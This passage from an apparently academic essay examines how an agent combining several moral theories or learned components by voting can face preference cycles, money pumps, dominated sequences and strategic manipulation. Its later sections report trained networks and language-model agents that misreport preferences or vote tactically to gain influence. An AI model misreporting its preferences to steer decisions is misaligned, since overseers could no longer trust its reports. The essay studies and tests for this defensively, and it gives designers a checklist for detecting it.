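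The first thing to check about a cycle is whether it depends on a close score. B scores 10 on rights and C scores 9, and a learned scoring system could easily be wrong by that much. If a more careful assessment put C slightly ahead, C would beat both A and B by 0.60 to 0.40, and the cycle would disappear.

### How often cycles arise

Any two components in the library fund case outweigh the third, so weighting them by credence has the same effect as giving each one vote. If each component is equally likely to have any of the six possible strict rankings, independently of the others, then 12 of the 216 (6³) possible combinations are cyclic, and the chance of a cycle is about 5.6 per cent. With a very large number of voters, the chance rises to about 8.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues sampled different ways of dividing voters among the six rankings and found that about 6 per cent of them gave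 a cycle.

Adding options makes cycles much more likely. In simulations with 25 voters and random rankings, the chance that no option beats all the others was 8 per cent with three options, 24 per cent with five and 48 per cent with ten. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more voters, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the options approaches one exponentially fast as the number of options grows. With exactly three voters, the chance that some option beats all the others shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of options. Within limits, the same rates hold if some options tend to rank higher than others. Cycles are therefore likely in a system that votes on hundreds of candidate responses, at least if its components rank the responses independently.

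Cycles seem to be much rarer in public elections. Todd and Volić (2026) report in *BallotRank* that one candidate beat all the others in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections. The same was true of only 74 per cent of 22,309 internet polls, although some of the rest may have had ties rather than cycles. The number of voters seems to matter a lot. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17 per cent of its non-political polls with at least ten votes, but in only 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300. An agent with three components is more like a tiny poll than a public election, so we can infer little about it from the low election figures.

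Correlation between components is a better reason for optimism. In a cycle with three components and three options, any two components disagree about two of the three pairs of options, while two random rankings disagree about one and a half on average. A cycle therefore requires more disagreement than random rankings have on average, and anything that makes the components agree more often makes cycles rarer.

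To see how much rarer, suppose that each component has a probability r of adopting some common ranking, perhaps because they all respond to the same obvious harm, and otherwise ranks the options at random. If two or three components adopt the common ranking, they win every vote together and there is no cycle. If one or none does, the chance of a cycle is still 1 in 18. The overall chance is

(1 − r)² (1 + 2r) / 18,

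which is 5.6 per cent when r is 0, 2.8 per cent when r is 0.5 and 0.6 per cent when r is 0.8.

But these averages include many easy decisions, and an agent most needs a vote when its components rank different options first. If three components each rank a different option first and order the other two at random, the chance of a cycle is one in four.

There is also some evidence that individual people have cyclic preferences. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) drew on an experiment in which people chose between possible marriage partners who differed on three criteria. May explained circular choices as the result of a vote among a person's criteria, and argued that utility theory, whether ordinal or cardinal, cannot describe people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations because it requires them to be transitive.

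People's circular choices are weaker evidence of intransitive preferences than they seem, because people also choose inconsistently when they are unsure or when the options are close. Psychologists who reviewed more than twenty studies of intransitive choice concluded that clear evidence of intransitive preferences was still lacking. A program that computes weighted majorities exactly has no such noise, so any cycle it finds is in the majorities themselves.

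### Running the money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a new professor who has cyclic preferences among three job contracts. The professor pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer.

The same thing can happen in the library fund case. Suppose the agent plans to do A but has not yet touched the stranger's account. Someone offers to change the plan for a small fee, then makes two more offers on the same terms. Paying each fee lowers the outcome by 0.1 on every component's scale.

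| Step | Agent now has | Credence in favour | Welfare | Rights | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | – | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| First trade | C, one fee paid | 0.60 | −0.1 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Second trade | B, two fees paid | 0.75 | 1.8 | 9.8 | −0.2 |
| Third trade | A, three fees paid | 0.65 | 9.7 | −0.3 | 2.7 |

A majority approves every trade, but all three components rank the last row below the first. The agent could have kept the first row by doing nothing, so the sequence of trades is dominated, and the trader can start again.

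The fee has to be small enough not to change any vote. The rights component scores B only 1 point above C, so a fee of more than 1 point would have stopped the second trade. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one option to another would give up some small amount to get it.

### An agent that looks ahead

The pump above works on an agent that treats each offer as if it were the last. If the agent knows that all three offers are coming, it can work backwards from the end:

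- At the third offer it would swap B for A.
- Accepting the second offer would therefore mean ending up with A and three fees to pay. The agent prefers to stay with C, so it would refuse.
- Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up with C. The agent prefers this to A, so it accepts.

It ends up building the library after paying one fee, and nobody has exploited it. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version of the argument, but he has another, which he calls the Upfront Money Pump. The agent again starts with A. The trader first asks for a fee of 0.1 to leave the agent with A and make no more offers. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer a free swap to B, and if it refuses that, a free swap to C.

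At the last offer, the agent would swap A for C, so refusing B would leave it with C. Since B beats C by 0.75 to 0.25, it would accept B. Refusing to pay the fee would therefore leave it with B. Keeping A and paying the fee beats B by 0.65 to 0.35, so the agent pays to keep what it already had. It does this because it correctly predicts how it would vote later. The trader could charge almost 3 points before the promises component switched its vote to B.

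Gustafsson also describes a longer version that extracts over a million dollars from the agent, assuming that small cash bonuses do not change its preferences.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, had already found a pump that works on agents who look ahead, using a trader who keeps coming back. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, identify a weakness in it. Working backwards normally assumes that an agent will choose rationally, and trust itself to do so, even after an irrational choice. In the Upfront Money Pump, the choice the agent should make at each stage ends the series, so the argument does not depend on what the agent would do after a mistake.

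Another defence is a rule against any step that may lead to a result the agent would not have chosen from the full list at the start. Paying for A is such a result, since the agent could have chosen A for free, so it refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that the agent still expects to end up with B if it refuses, and still prefers paying for A to getting B. He also constructs a pump from gambles over A, B and C in which both paying and refusing lead to results the agent would not have chosen from the full list, so the rule gives it no reason to refuse.

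### An agent that sticks to a plan

Choosing a plan in advance does not help if the agent reconsiders at every step. In the first pump, it could aim for B and make the first two trades. At the third offer, only A and B are still available, and it prefers A. To avoid the loss, it has to keep to its plan even though a majority of its components would now vote to abandon it. Philosophers call this resolute choice.

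Gustafsson examines six accounts of how resolute choice might work and rejects them all. His main objections are these:

- **Acting against current preferences.** An agent's preferences should already include everything it cares about. If it now prefers to abandon the plan after taking everything into account, following the plan is irrational.
- **Changing preferences to fit the plan.** This stops the pump, but an agent that has to replace its cyclic preferences to avoid exploitation has conceded that there was something wrong with them.
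- **Losing the ability to deviate.** People who make a plan can still break it. If an agent really can tie its own hands, that is an extra option, which belongs in the description of the problem and may have a price of its own.
- **Caring about keeping to plans, or about not being pumped.** By the third offer, the chance to keep A for free has gone. Caring about it at that point means caring about a sunk cost.
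- **Following the plan unless the agent prefers not to.** A majority does prefer to leave the plan, so this changes nothing here.

Critics have focused on an assumption behind several of these objections, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. It says that how an agent should choose depends only on what it can still reach, not on what it did or turned down earlier. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a LessWrong post, calls this very restrictive and questions why arguments that rely on such unrealistic assumptions should count against cyclic preferences, but it stops short of calling those preferences acceptable. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* also provisionally rejects Gustafsson's conclusion, and objects that many of his other pumps work only on agents with complete preferences. His pump against cycles does not assume completeness, so this objection does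 not affect it. Rabinowicz doubts that exploitability proves irrationality at all. He accepts that resolute agents escape his own pump, though he does not think rationality requires resoluteness.

Part of this disagreement disappears once we separate two questions. Gustafsson asks whether cyclic preferences are rational. He doesn't claim that money pumps are likely, because he thinks an agent's rationality should not depend on the situations it happens to meet. Someone building an agent mainly wants to know whether the agent will lose anything. The builder can store the result of a vote and block any further vote on the same matter. Gustafsson's point that people can always break their plans has little force against such a machine, and the builder can often do the work of installing the block before any trader arrives.

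An agent that blocks later votes still needs some other rule to choose its plan in the first place, because plans to end up with A, B or C form the same cycle as the options themselves.

### An agent that refuses the trades

A common reply to money pumps, which also comes up in discussion of *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, is that the agent can refuse to trade. An agent that refuses every trade never pays a fee but is stuck with whatever it had at the start. Suppose somebody offers a single free swap from A to C and will make no further offers, so there is no risk of exploitation. Components with 0.60 of the credence favour the swap. An agent that never trades would still keep A and take the stranger's money, only because that was its original plan.

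A narrower policy is to refuse only trades that would leave the agent worse off on every component than something it previously had or could have kept. In the first pump, an agent with this policy accepts C and then B but refuses the third trade, because A with three fees is worse on every component than the A it started with, so it ends up with B and two fees. In the Upfront Money Pump, it refuses to pay for A and then takes B for free.

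Gustafsson would object that this agent honours sunk costs, since at the third offer A with three fees beats B with two, with a majority of 0.65. That may be a fair criticism of the agent's rationality, but a designer could reasonably accept this behaviour in return for a guarantee that the agent never ends up worse off on every component than it began.

To follow this policy, the agent has to keep a record of what it has given up and notice when offers from different people form a single series. Even then, it ends up with B only because of the order of the offers, so whoever controls that order has some control over the result.

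### Losing without a cycle

Money pumps depend on a cycle, but separate votes can leave every component worse off even without a cycle. Suppose the agent votes on three unrelated motions. Each motion gives two components a gain of 1 and the third a loss of 3, and each component is outvoted once. All three motions pass, so each component ends with a net loss of 1.

| Outcome | Welfare | Rights | Promises | Credence in favour |
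|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion 1 passes | +1 | +1 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Motion 2 passes | +1 | −3 | +1 | 0.65 |
| Motion 3 passes | −3 | +1 | +1 | 0.60 |
| All three pass | −1 | −1 | −1 | – |
| None passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

This example involves no trader, and each vote has only two possible results, so none of them can be cyclic. The agent approves all three motions and ends up with −1 on every component, when refusing them all would have left each at 0.

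Foresight does not help either, because the gains and losses from each motion are the same whatever happens to the others. Even if the agent expects motion 3 to pass, motions 1 and 2 still each have a majority. The loss arises because majority voting treats a gain of 1 and a loss of 3 as equally important. If the agent instead maximised a sum of the components' scores with fixed positive weights, it would never choose a plan that was worse on every component than another available plan, because the other plan would have a higher total. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that problems like this push people away from voting and towards maximising expected choiceworthiness, which requires intertheoretic comparisons.

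Newberry and Ord trace the intransitivity to how a moral parliament distributes influence. A theory's number of delegates depends only on the agent's credence in it, so in a narrow vote delegates cannot concede a decision they care little about in exchange for a later one they care about a great deal. The same arrangement protects the agent from fanaticism, in which an improbable theory dominates because it assigns enormous stakes to every decision. Newberry and Ord think some intransitivity is nearly unavoidable for any approach that avoids fanaticism, and they cite a result by Nick Beckstead about the alternatives.

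If the delegates could consider all three motions at once, they could trade votes. The welfare delegates could oppose motion 2, which hurts rights, and in return the rights delegates could oppose motion 3, which hurts welfare. Only the promises delegates would support those two motions, so both would fail. Motion 1 would pass, leaving welfare and rights with +1 each and promises with −3. No other plan is better for all three components, so the sequence is no longer dominated, but the promises component does worse than without the trade.

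### How much to decide in one vote

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and is unsure how much the welfare of pigs and clams matters. Her moral parliament could vote on this one dinner, on what she should eat for dinner in general, or on everything she will ever do.

If the parliament votes on decisions one at a time, it can produce dominated sequences. The more decisions it votes on together, the smaller this problem becomes, and a single vote on Kira's whole life would remove it entirely. But nobody could work out what such a vote would decide. Three yes-or-no decisions make eight possible plans, and thirty make more than a billion, even before counting plans in which later choices depend on how earlier ones turn out. Newberry and Ord concede that the lifetime vote might be perfect in theory but offer hardly any practical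 guidance.

Their own proposal is to follow common sense and convene the parliament for decisions that seem suitable, such as those with significant moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. This tells the agent when to hold a vote but not which decisions to group together. All three motions in the table could meet this standard, and the agent would still lose by voting on them separately. (Methods that normalize scores face a similar question about how many options to include.)

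Voting on plans for a limited period is an obvious compromise, but it can bring cycles back. With the three motions, passing only motion 1 beats passing none by 0.75 to 0.25, and passing motions 1 and 2 beats passing only motion 1 by 0.65 to 0.35. But passing none beats passing motions 1 and 2 by 0.60 to 0.40, because passing those two gives welfare +2 and the other two components −2 each. These plans form a cycle even though the separate votes on the motions did not.

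Voting on plans is still an improvement, because the agent can first remove every plan that all its components rank below the same alternative. This removes the plan to pass all three motions. The agent should do this before holding any pairwise votes, because a majority prefers passing all three motions to passing only motions 1 and 2, and a badly ordered series of votes could end with all three passed.

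Plans often involve chance, which can cause further cycles. *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* gives examples in which majority voting is transitive over a set of options but stops being so when voters can also choose lotteries between them. This can happen with three components that judge lotteries by their average score, even with three options and one coin toss.

| Component | P | Q | R | Coin toss between Q and R |
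|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the components have equal weight, P beats Q and R, and Q beats R, so there is no cycle among the original options. Adding the coin toss creates one, because the first two components prefer the coin toss to P, and the first and third prefer Q to the coin toss. The agent now prefers P to Q, Q to the coin toss, and the coin toss to P.

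Planning in blocks also fails to prevent losses that arise across blocks. Suppose the agent considers motions 1 and 2 together and motion 3 later. The first block contains the cycle described above, so the agent needs a tie-breaking rule. If the rule selects passing both motions, motion 3 then passes by 0.60 to 0.40, and every component ends up at −1. If the earlier decisions are still reversible, the agent can catch this by checking whether all its components would prefer to undo them. The check doesn't help once the agent has carried them out, so the case for planning decisions in the same block is strongest when they are irreversible.

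For similar decisions, it may be better to vote on a single policy that covers them all. Suppose the agent expects many motions that give two components a small gain at a large cost to the third, and expects each component to bear the cost about equally often. It can hold one vote on whether to approve all motions of this kind. Approving them has a negative expected value for every component, so all three vote against it. This vote has only two options, so it cannot produce a cycle, and the agent does not have to compare a billion plans.

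Under this policy, the agent cannot make exceptions, even for a motion that every component would have supported. The policy also works only if the components take turns losing. If most motions in a class go against the promises component, then the welfare and rights components have reason to approve the whole class, and the promises component loses repeatedly. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how someone sorts decisions into classes, and a person who knows how the components will vote can choose the classes to get a particular result.

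## Testing whether components can gain by voting strategically

A person who sorts decisions into classes steers the agent's votes from outside, and a component might also steer them from inside by reporting a ranking that differs from its own. The objection to inner voting depends on this being possible. Social choice theory shows that under almost every voting rule, a voter can sometimes gain by reporting a false ranking, but it is less clear that a moral theory or a scoring system inside an agent can misreport its ranking.

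### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A voter manipulates a rule when it submits a false ranking and gets a result it prefers to the one its true ranking would have produced. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that every rule which picks a single winner from rankings, without using chance, has at least one of these features:

- For some combination of rankings, some voter can manipulate the rule.
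- One voter always gets its favourite among the options that can win.
- No more than two options can ever win.

Nothing in this list depends on IIA or on a transitive overall ranking. An agent that tolerates cycles still has to choose something, and the theorem covers whatever rule it uses to choose. The objection is therefore wrong to imply that giving up a transitive ranking would prevent manipulation. A majority vote between two fixed options is safe from manipulation, because a false report can only help the option that the voter likes less.

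The theorem guarantees only that a rule fails for at least one combination of rankings, and that combination may never come up. A designer therefore has to look at particular cases.

### A false ranking in the library fund case

Suppose the agent uses the Borda count, in which each component gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower. The agent multiplies each component's points by its credence in that component, then adds up the results.

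| Reports | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three components report their true rankings | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Promises reports A, C, B instead of C, A, B | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.60 |

With true rankings, B wins and the agent spends the library fund on medicine, which the promises component ranks last. If the promises component instead ranks A above C, A wins and the agent takes the stranger's money. C, the library, would not have won anyway. The rights component ranks A last but cannot prevent this, because it already gives A no points and B the maximum.

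A vote this small is easy to test completely. Each component has five false rankings, so there are fifteen single misreports to try, and this is the only one that helps the component making it. Welfare also ranks A above the winner, B. But if it puts B last, C rises to 1.25 and wins, and welfare ranks C lowest.

Changing the voting rule may only change which component can gain by voting strategically. Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, A wins with 0.40. If Rights votes for C instead of its true first choice, B, then C wins with 0.60. The agent then builds the library instead of stealing. Components with most of the credence prefer that outcome, so strategic voting does not always make the decision worse.

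Asking for scores instead of rankings does not remove the problem either. If the agent added up the credence-weighted scores as they stand, C would win with 5.65 to A's 4.75. Welfare could make A win by reporting a score of 13 for A instead of 10, which would raise A's total to 5.95.

Some voting theorists have looked for voting rules that are computationally hard to manipulate. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reports that John Bartholdi and James Orlin showed this can be true of the single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates one by one. That difficulty may help in an election with dozens of candidates, but a component ranking three options has only five false rankings to try.

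### Rules that use chance

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extends the theorem to rules that turn rankings into a probability for each option. A voter manipulates such a rule if a false ranking gives it a higher expected utility than its true ranking would. Gibbard gives two simple examples of rules that no voter can manipulate.

One is to draw a ballot at random and adopt its first choice. For weighted components, the chance of drawing each ballot would equal that component's credence, so in the library fund case A would have a probability of 0.40, B 0.35 and C 0.25. A component that ranked another option above its favourite would only make its favourite less likely to be chosen.

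The other method is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. In the library fund case, each option wins one of the three possible pairings, so each has a one-in-three chance of being chosen.

Gibbard proved that every rule immune to manipulation is a random mixture of rules like these, each of which either ignores all ballots but one or restricts the result to a fixed pair of options. If we also require that the rule never choose an option that every voter ranks below another, only lotteries among dictators remain when there are three or more options. Drawing two options fails this requirement because, if every component ranked A, B, C, the agent would still choose B whenever it drew B and C. Aanund Hylland later showed that rules using cardinal scores do no better.

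A lottery among dictators can miss a good compromise. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives an example with two theories. One scores three actions at 0, 99 and 100, and the other scores them at 100, 99 and 0. With equal credences, drawing a dictator gives each theory an expected score of 50, although the middle action would give both of them 99. Gibbard proved that this loss is unavoidable in general. If a rule is immune to manipulation and never produces a lottery that all the voters would exchange for another, it has a single fixed dictator.

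### Who sets the order of the votes

Someone can also control the result even when every component reports its true ranking. In the library fund case, the choice can depend on how the agent groups its options. If the agent votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the choice can also depend on which option it held back.

| First vote | Option held back | Winner if components vote honestly | Winner if all components look ahead |
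|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |

If the components vote honestly, the option held back until last always wins. Anyone who wants the agent to build the library (option C) only has to arrange for it to come up last.

The last column shows what happens if each component foresees the second vote. In the first row, welfare can work out that A will lose to C, its least favourite. It does better by voting for B against A, because B then beats C. This foresight changes the winner in every row, but whoever sets the order can still get any of the three results, as long as they know which way the components vote.

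Controlling the list of options can be just as useful. Suppose we add a fourth option, a wasteful version of A that every component ranks directly below A. Under the Borda count, A now scores 2.05 and both B and C score 1.45, so adding it switches the agent's choice from B to A.

### Whether a component can misreport

MacAskill and colleagues argue that strategic voting cannot occur because the agent knows its theories' real rankings. Voting theorists often favour rules that elect any option able to beat every other in pairwise votes, partly because voters seldom gain by lying under such rules. MacAskill and colleagues therefore give that advantage no weight and choose between rules on other grounds.

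Newberry and Ord have a harder problem, because the delegates in their moral parliament negotiate and trade votes. They recommend that the delegates vote in the belief that a lottery will choose the option, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The agent actually takes the option with the most votes. The delegates can hold this false belief because the parliament is imaginary and its designer can stipulate what they believe. In a footnote, Newberry and Ord suggest that one could sidestep the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in a similar way.

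In the library fund case, the outcome depends on that stipulation. Leaving bargaining aside, Gibbard's result implies that delegates who believe in the lottery should vote for their favourites, and A wins with 0.40. If the rights delegates found out that the option with the most votes would win, they would switch to C, and the agent would build the library.

Newberry and Ord also point out that other approaches to moral uncertainty correspond to parliaments with particular rules. For example, maximising expected choiceworthiness is like a vote in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins, provided nobody votes strategically or negotiates. A person who works out each theory's scores themselves meets that condition automatically.

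Unlike theories, a machine's components may produce their own votes and learn from the results, so it is not enough to stipulate that they don't know the real voting rule. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time, and a learning system that observes thousands of decisions could similarly adapt to the real rule.

### Moral theories trained as voters

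Ecoffet and Lehman built such a machine in 2021. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and gave each moral theory its own reward. Their agents moved around simple boards of squares, called gridworlds, that represented versions of the trolley problem. In the classic version, a runaway trolley is heading for X people, where X varies from 1 to 10, and the agent can flip a switch to send it towards one bystander instead. The utilitarian reward counts everyone harmed, while the deontological reward counts only the harm that the agent causes.

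They called their first method Nash voting. It works as follows.

1. At the start of an episode, each theory receives the same voting budget.
2. At every move, each theory assigns a vote to each available action. A vote can be any number, and negative numbers count against the action.
3. The program multiplies the votes by the theories' credences and adds them up. The agent takes the action with the highest total.
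4. The program deducts the size of each theory's votes from its budget. If a theory tries to spend more than it has left, the program shrinks its votes to fit, and the theory has nothing for the rest of the episode.
5. Two neural networks, one for each theory, learn how to vote. Training rewards each network only for results that its own theory scores highly.

Training aims at a Nash equilibrium, in which neither network could do better by changing only its own votes. These components can misreport, because nothing requires a network's votes to match the strength of its theory's preferences.

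The networks learned to vote tactically. In the classic trolley problem, the theory with more credence determined the action regardless of X, the number of people on the track. One would expect a small credence in utilitarianism to be enough to flip the switch when X is 10 and a much larger one to be needed when X is 2. This did not happen under Nash voting because both theories did best by putting all their votes behind their preferred action, even when little was at stake for them.

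A harder version of the problem offered a compromise.

| Outcome | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Flip the switch, harming two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, harming X people | −X | 0 |

Flipping the switch scores only 1 point lower than pushing the man under utilitarianism, and 3 points higher under deontology. It seems a sensible compromise when the credences are close and X is large, but Nash voting never selected it, apart from minor artefacts.

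Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.55 and deontology 0.45, each has a budget of 1, and they vote once. Utilitarianism puts its whole budget on pushing, for a weighted vote of 0.55. Deontology can spend a share s of its budget against pushing and the rest on another action. Pushing then gets 0.55 − 0.45s and the other action gets 0.45 − 0.45s, so pushing wins by 0.10 whatever s is. The theory with more credence never needs to compromise, so in a single decision between two theories, Nash voting amounts to following that theory.

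Ecoffet and Lehman found two changes that helped. One was to put two trolley problems in the same episode, without refilling the budgets or revealing the second X in advance. When little was at stake in the first problem, the theories saved some of their budget for the second, so the result began to depend on the stakes.

The other change was to hide which theory the opponent represented. During training, each network had to vote on behalf of utilitarianism, deontology or an altered deontology with an especially strong preference against flipping the switch, and its opponent could represent any of the three. When utilitarianism then faced ordinary deontology in testing, the agent sometimes flipped the switch. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that the lack of compromise arose partly because each theory's network had enough information about its opponent to counter it.

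This is weak support for Newberry and Ord's idea of keeping delegates ignorant. In the single vote above, utilitarianism wins by using its whole voting budget on pushing, whoever the opponent is, so ignorance could not produce a compromise there. The compromises probably arose because the agent voted at every move, which forced the theories to guess when to use their budgets, or because training had not settled. Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant only once and report that Nash voting was often unstable. Where training did not settle, they chose by eye the snapshot that seemed closest to an equilibrium.

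Their paper describes two further ways for a theory to gain influence. A theory might steer the agent into situations where its rival has a lot at stake, so that the rival exhausts its budget. They did not test this. A theory might also gain by splitting. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget, and the designer scales budgets, rather than votes, by credence. With credences of 0.60 and 0.40, utilitarianism can cast a vote of √0.6, or about 0.77, and deontology one of √0.4, or about 0.63. If deontology splits into two versions with credences of 0.20 each, their combined vote is 2√0.2, or about 0.89, and deontology wins. Nash voting avoids this by scaling the votes.

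The authors' other method, variance voting, takes the choice of vote away from the theories altogether and computes it from their scores.

### Later systems with competing components

Engineers have since built other systems in which separate components compete for control, although the components usually represent tasks, not moral theories. *Auction-Based Scheduling* (Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan, 2023) describes a system with two objectives, each with its own policy. The policies bid from fixed budgets for the right to choose the next action, and the aim is to find a path through a graph that satisfies both objectives. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games* (2026) extends this approach to more than two objectives. Strategic bidding does no harm if some path satisfies every objective, but the library fund case has no option that all three components rank first.

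Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, trained competing policies for cases where not all objectives can be achieved. In one of their simulations, a robot has to feed up to eight wandering cats before they disappear, and each cat has a policy that is rewarded only for feeding that cat. At regular intervals the policies bid, and the highest bidder controls the robot for a while. When there was no penalty for bidding, every policy overbid and performance suffered. Shabadi and Mallik therefore subtracted a penalty proportional to the bid from the bidder's reward. In one version only the winner is penalized, and in the other every bidder is.

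The penalties worked well. The robot's score, the number of cats it fed minus the number it missed, averaged 72.5 when all policies were penalised for their bids and 49.4 when only the winner was. The best single policy trained on the total reward averaged −14.2. Very large penalties, however, discouraged policies from bidding at all. Shabadi and Mallik also prove a result for the case where only the winner is penalised. They define a policy's control gain as the difference between what it can expect if it wins the auction and the least it can expect if it loses. The policy with the largest control gain wins in any equilibrium without randomised bids, provided that its lead is big enough and the maximum bid is high enough.

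This is good evidence that a designer can make honest reporting advantageous, but the method relies on the cats' rewards having a common scale. The penalty is subtracted from each policy's own reward, so a policy that measures its rewards in larger numbers can bid higher. In the library fund case, each component has a control gain of 10, so the auction is a tie. If somebody rewrote the promises scores on a scale from 0 to 20, promises would win, although nothing about promises would have changed. The auction also doesn't take credences into account. A designer who wanted to use it for moral theories would first need a way to compare their scales.

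Language models could also serve as components, and there is some evidence that they can misreport to their advantage. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied procedures that pair participants with places according to their reported preferences. Under one procedure, the Boston mechanism, language-model agents with full information misreported their preferences and got better matches. Under a more complicated procedure, few gained, and misreporting often left them worse off. These agents were separate and competed with one another, so the result suggests that components inside one agent might be able to misreport to their advantage, but doesn't show that they would.

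Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have designed a more direct test. A language model is given its assigned preferences, everyone else's ballots and the voting rule, and then submits a ballot. A program checks every possible ballot to determine whether a false one would have produced a better outcome under the assigned preferences. The test covers 600 elections and five voting rules, with some instructions encouraging sincere voting and others strategic voting. Their paper reports baselines but no scores for language models.

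Wesley Holliday, Alexander Kristoffersen and Eric Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information about the other voters. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant-runoff voting was comparatively hard. If an agent's components learn to vote, the choice of voting rule therefore affects how soon they are likely to start manipulating the result.

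### A checklist for designers

Three questions help to establish whether strategic voting is a risk in a particular agent.

1. **Is any component optimized for its own influence?** Look at what its training rewards. If developers train a reward model to match human judgements and then freeze it, the agent's decisions never affect its training, so it has no way to learn which false reports pay. If a component's reward depends on what the agent does, as in Nash voting, training will favour any false report that works.

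2. **Who sets the options and their order?** Repeat the vote in every order, and again after adding near-copies of each option. If the winner changes, whoever controls the order or the list can influence the decision even when all the components are honest. A rule that considers all the options at once removes control of the order, but it may leave control of the list.

3. **Does the agent read off the scores, or do the components submit them?** Change the credences of the other components and see whether this component's report changes. In a one-off decision, an honest report stays the same. In a series of decisions it may change for an honest reason, because the value of an action now can depend on which component will win later. If the components do submit their own reports and the options are few, try every false ranking, as in the Borda example, to find out which of them pay.

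## Choosing a rule when components only rank

An agent whose components all report honestly still needs a rule for combining their rankings. Given the rankings in the library fund case, the agent would take the stranger's money under some well-known rules and spend the library fund on medicine under others. Arrow's theorem implies that each of these rules violates at least one of his conditions, so a designer has to compare the drawbacks of those violations.

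### Why a component might only rank

A moral theory supplies scores as well as a ranking if it also ranks gambles in a way that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. MacAskill and colleagues point out that many theories do not meet this condition. For example, a theory built to fit common-sense judgement may reproduce the Allais paradox. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million removed from both options, so no set of utilities fits both preferences.

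Kant's ethics violates a different axiom, continuity, which requires that for any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If a theory forbids running any risk of murder, however small, to avoid telling a lie, no such gamble exists, and nothing determines how much worse murder is than lying.

The economist Klaus Nehring also suggests, in *Impartial Ordinalism* (2023), that moral theories may be "intrinsically ordinal". Some theories may supply even less than a ranking. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, gives the example of an extreme libertarian view on which morality is only a list of absolute prohibitions, so options differ morally only in whether they are permissible.

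Some philosophers thought that theories that only rank options, and theories whose scores nobody can compare, made it hopeless to account for moral uncertainty. Derek Parfit called the problem "fatal". MacAskill and colleagues replied that elections have always worked with rankings alone, and looked for a voting rule that an agent could use.

Ecoffet and Lehman want theories to have Proportional Say, meaning that a theory's influence depends only on the agent's credence in it and not on the scale of its scores. This rules out dictatorship. By Arrow's theorem, an agent that rejects dictatorship, avoids using chance and requires a complete and transitive ranking in every case has to give up either IIA or Pareto, and the usual choice is to give up IIA.

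### Three rules and two answers

My Favourite Option, the rule applied earlier to the judge, chooses the option most likely to be right. This is plurality voting with credences as votes, so it chooses A in the library fund case.

The other two rules use pairwise votes. In the table below, each margin is the credence in components that rank the row's option above the column's, minus the credence in components that rank it below.

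| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst result | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| B | −0.30 | – | +0.50 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| C | +0.20 | −0.50 | – | −0.50 | −0.30 |

The Simpson–Kramer method chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Here it chooses A, whose worst defeat is a loss to C by 0.20. Simpson–Kramer is a Condorcet method, which means it chooses the option that beats every other in pairwise votes whenever there is one.

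MacAskill and colleagues define an option's Borda score on one theory as the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The Borda count multiplies each score by the credence in that theory, adds the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest sum. B has the highest sum in the last column, so it wins. Counting only the options ranked below, as in the earlier test for false rankings, gives the same order, with B at 1.10, A at 1.05 and C at 0.85.

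A small drop in the agent's credence in rights would reverse B's lead. With these three rankings, A's points exceed B's by 1 − 3r, where r is that credence, so B leads only when r is above one third. Here r is 0.35, so the agent spends the library fund instead of stealing.

MacAskill and colleagues favour the Borda count, partly because of its results in particular cases. It selects a retrial in the case of the judge, and it selects the job applicant they think is right in the case of the manager, whose three moral views have rotated rankings. They say that with rotated rankings, the ranking with the highest credence should win. But the rankings in the library fund case are also rotated, and welfare's ranking, which puts A first, has the highest credence. Simpson–Kramer satisfies this principle in every three-way cycle of this kind, while the Borda count violates it here, so the manager case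 is weak support for Borda.

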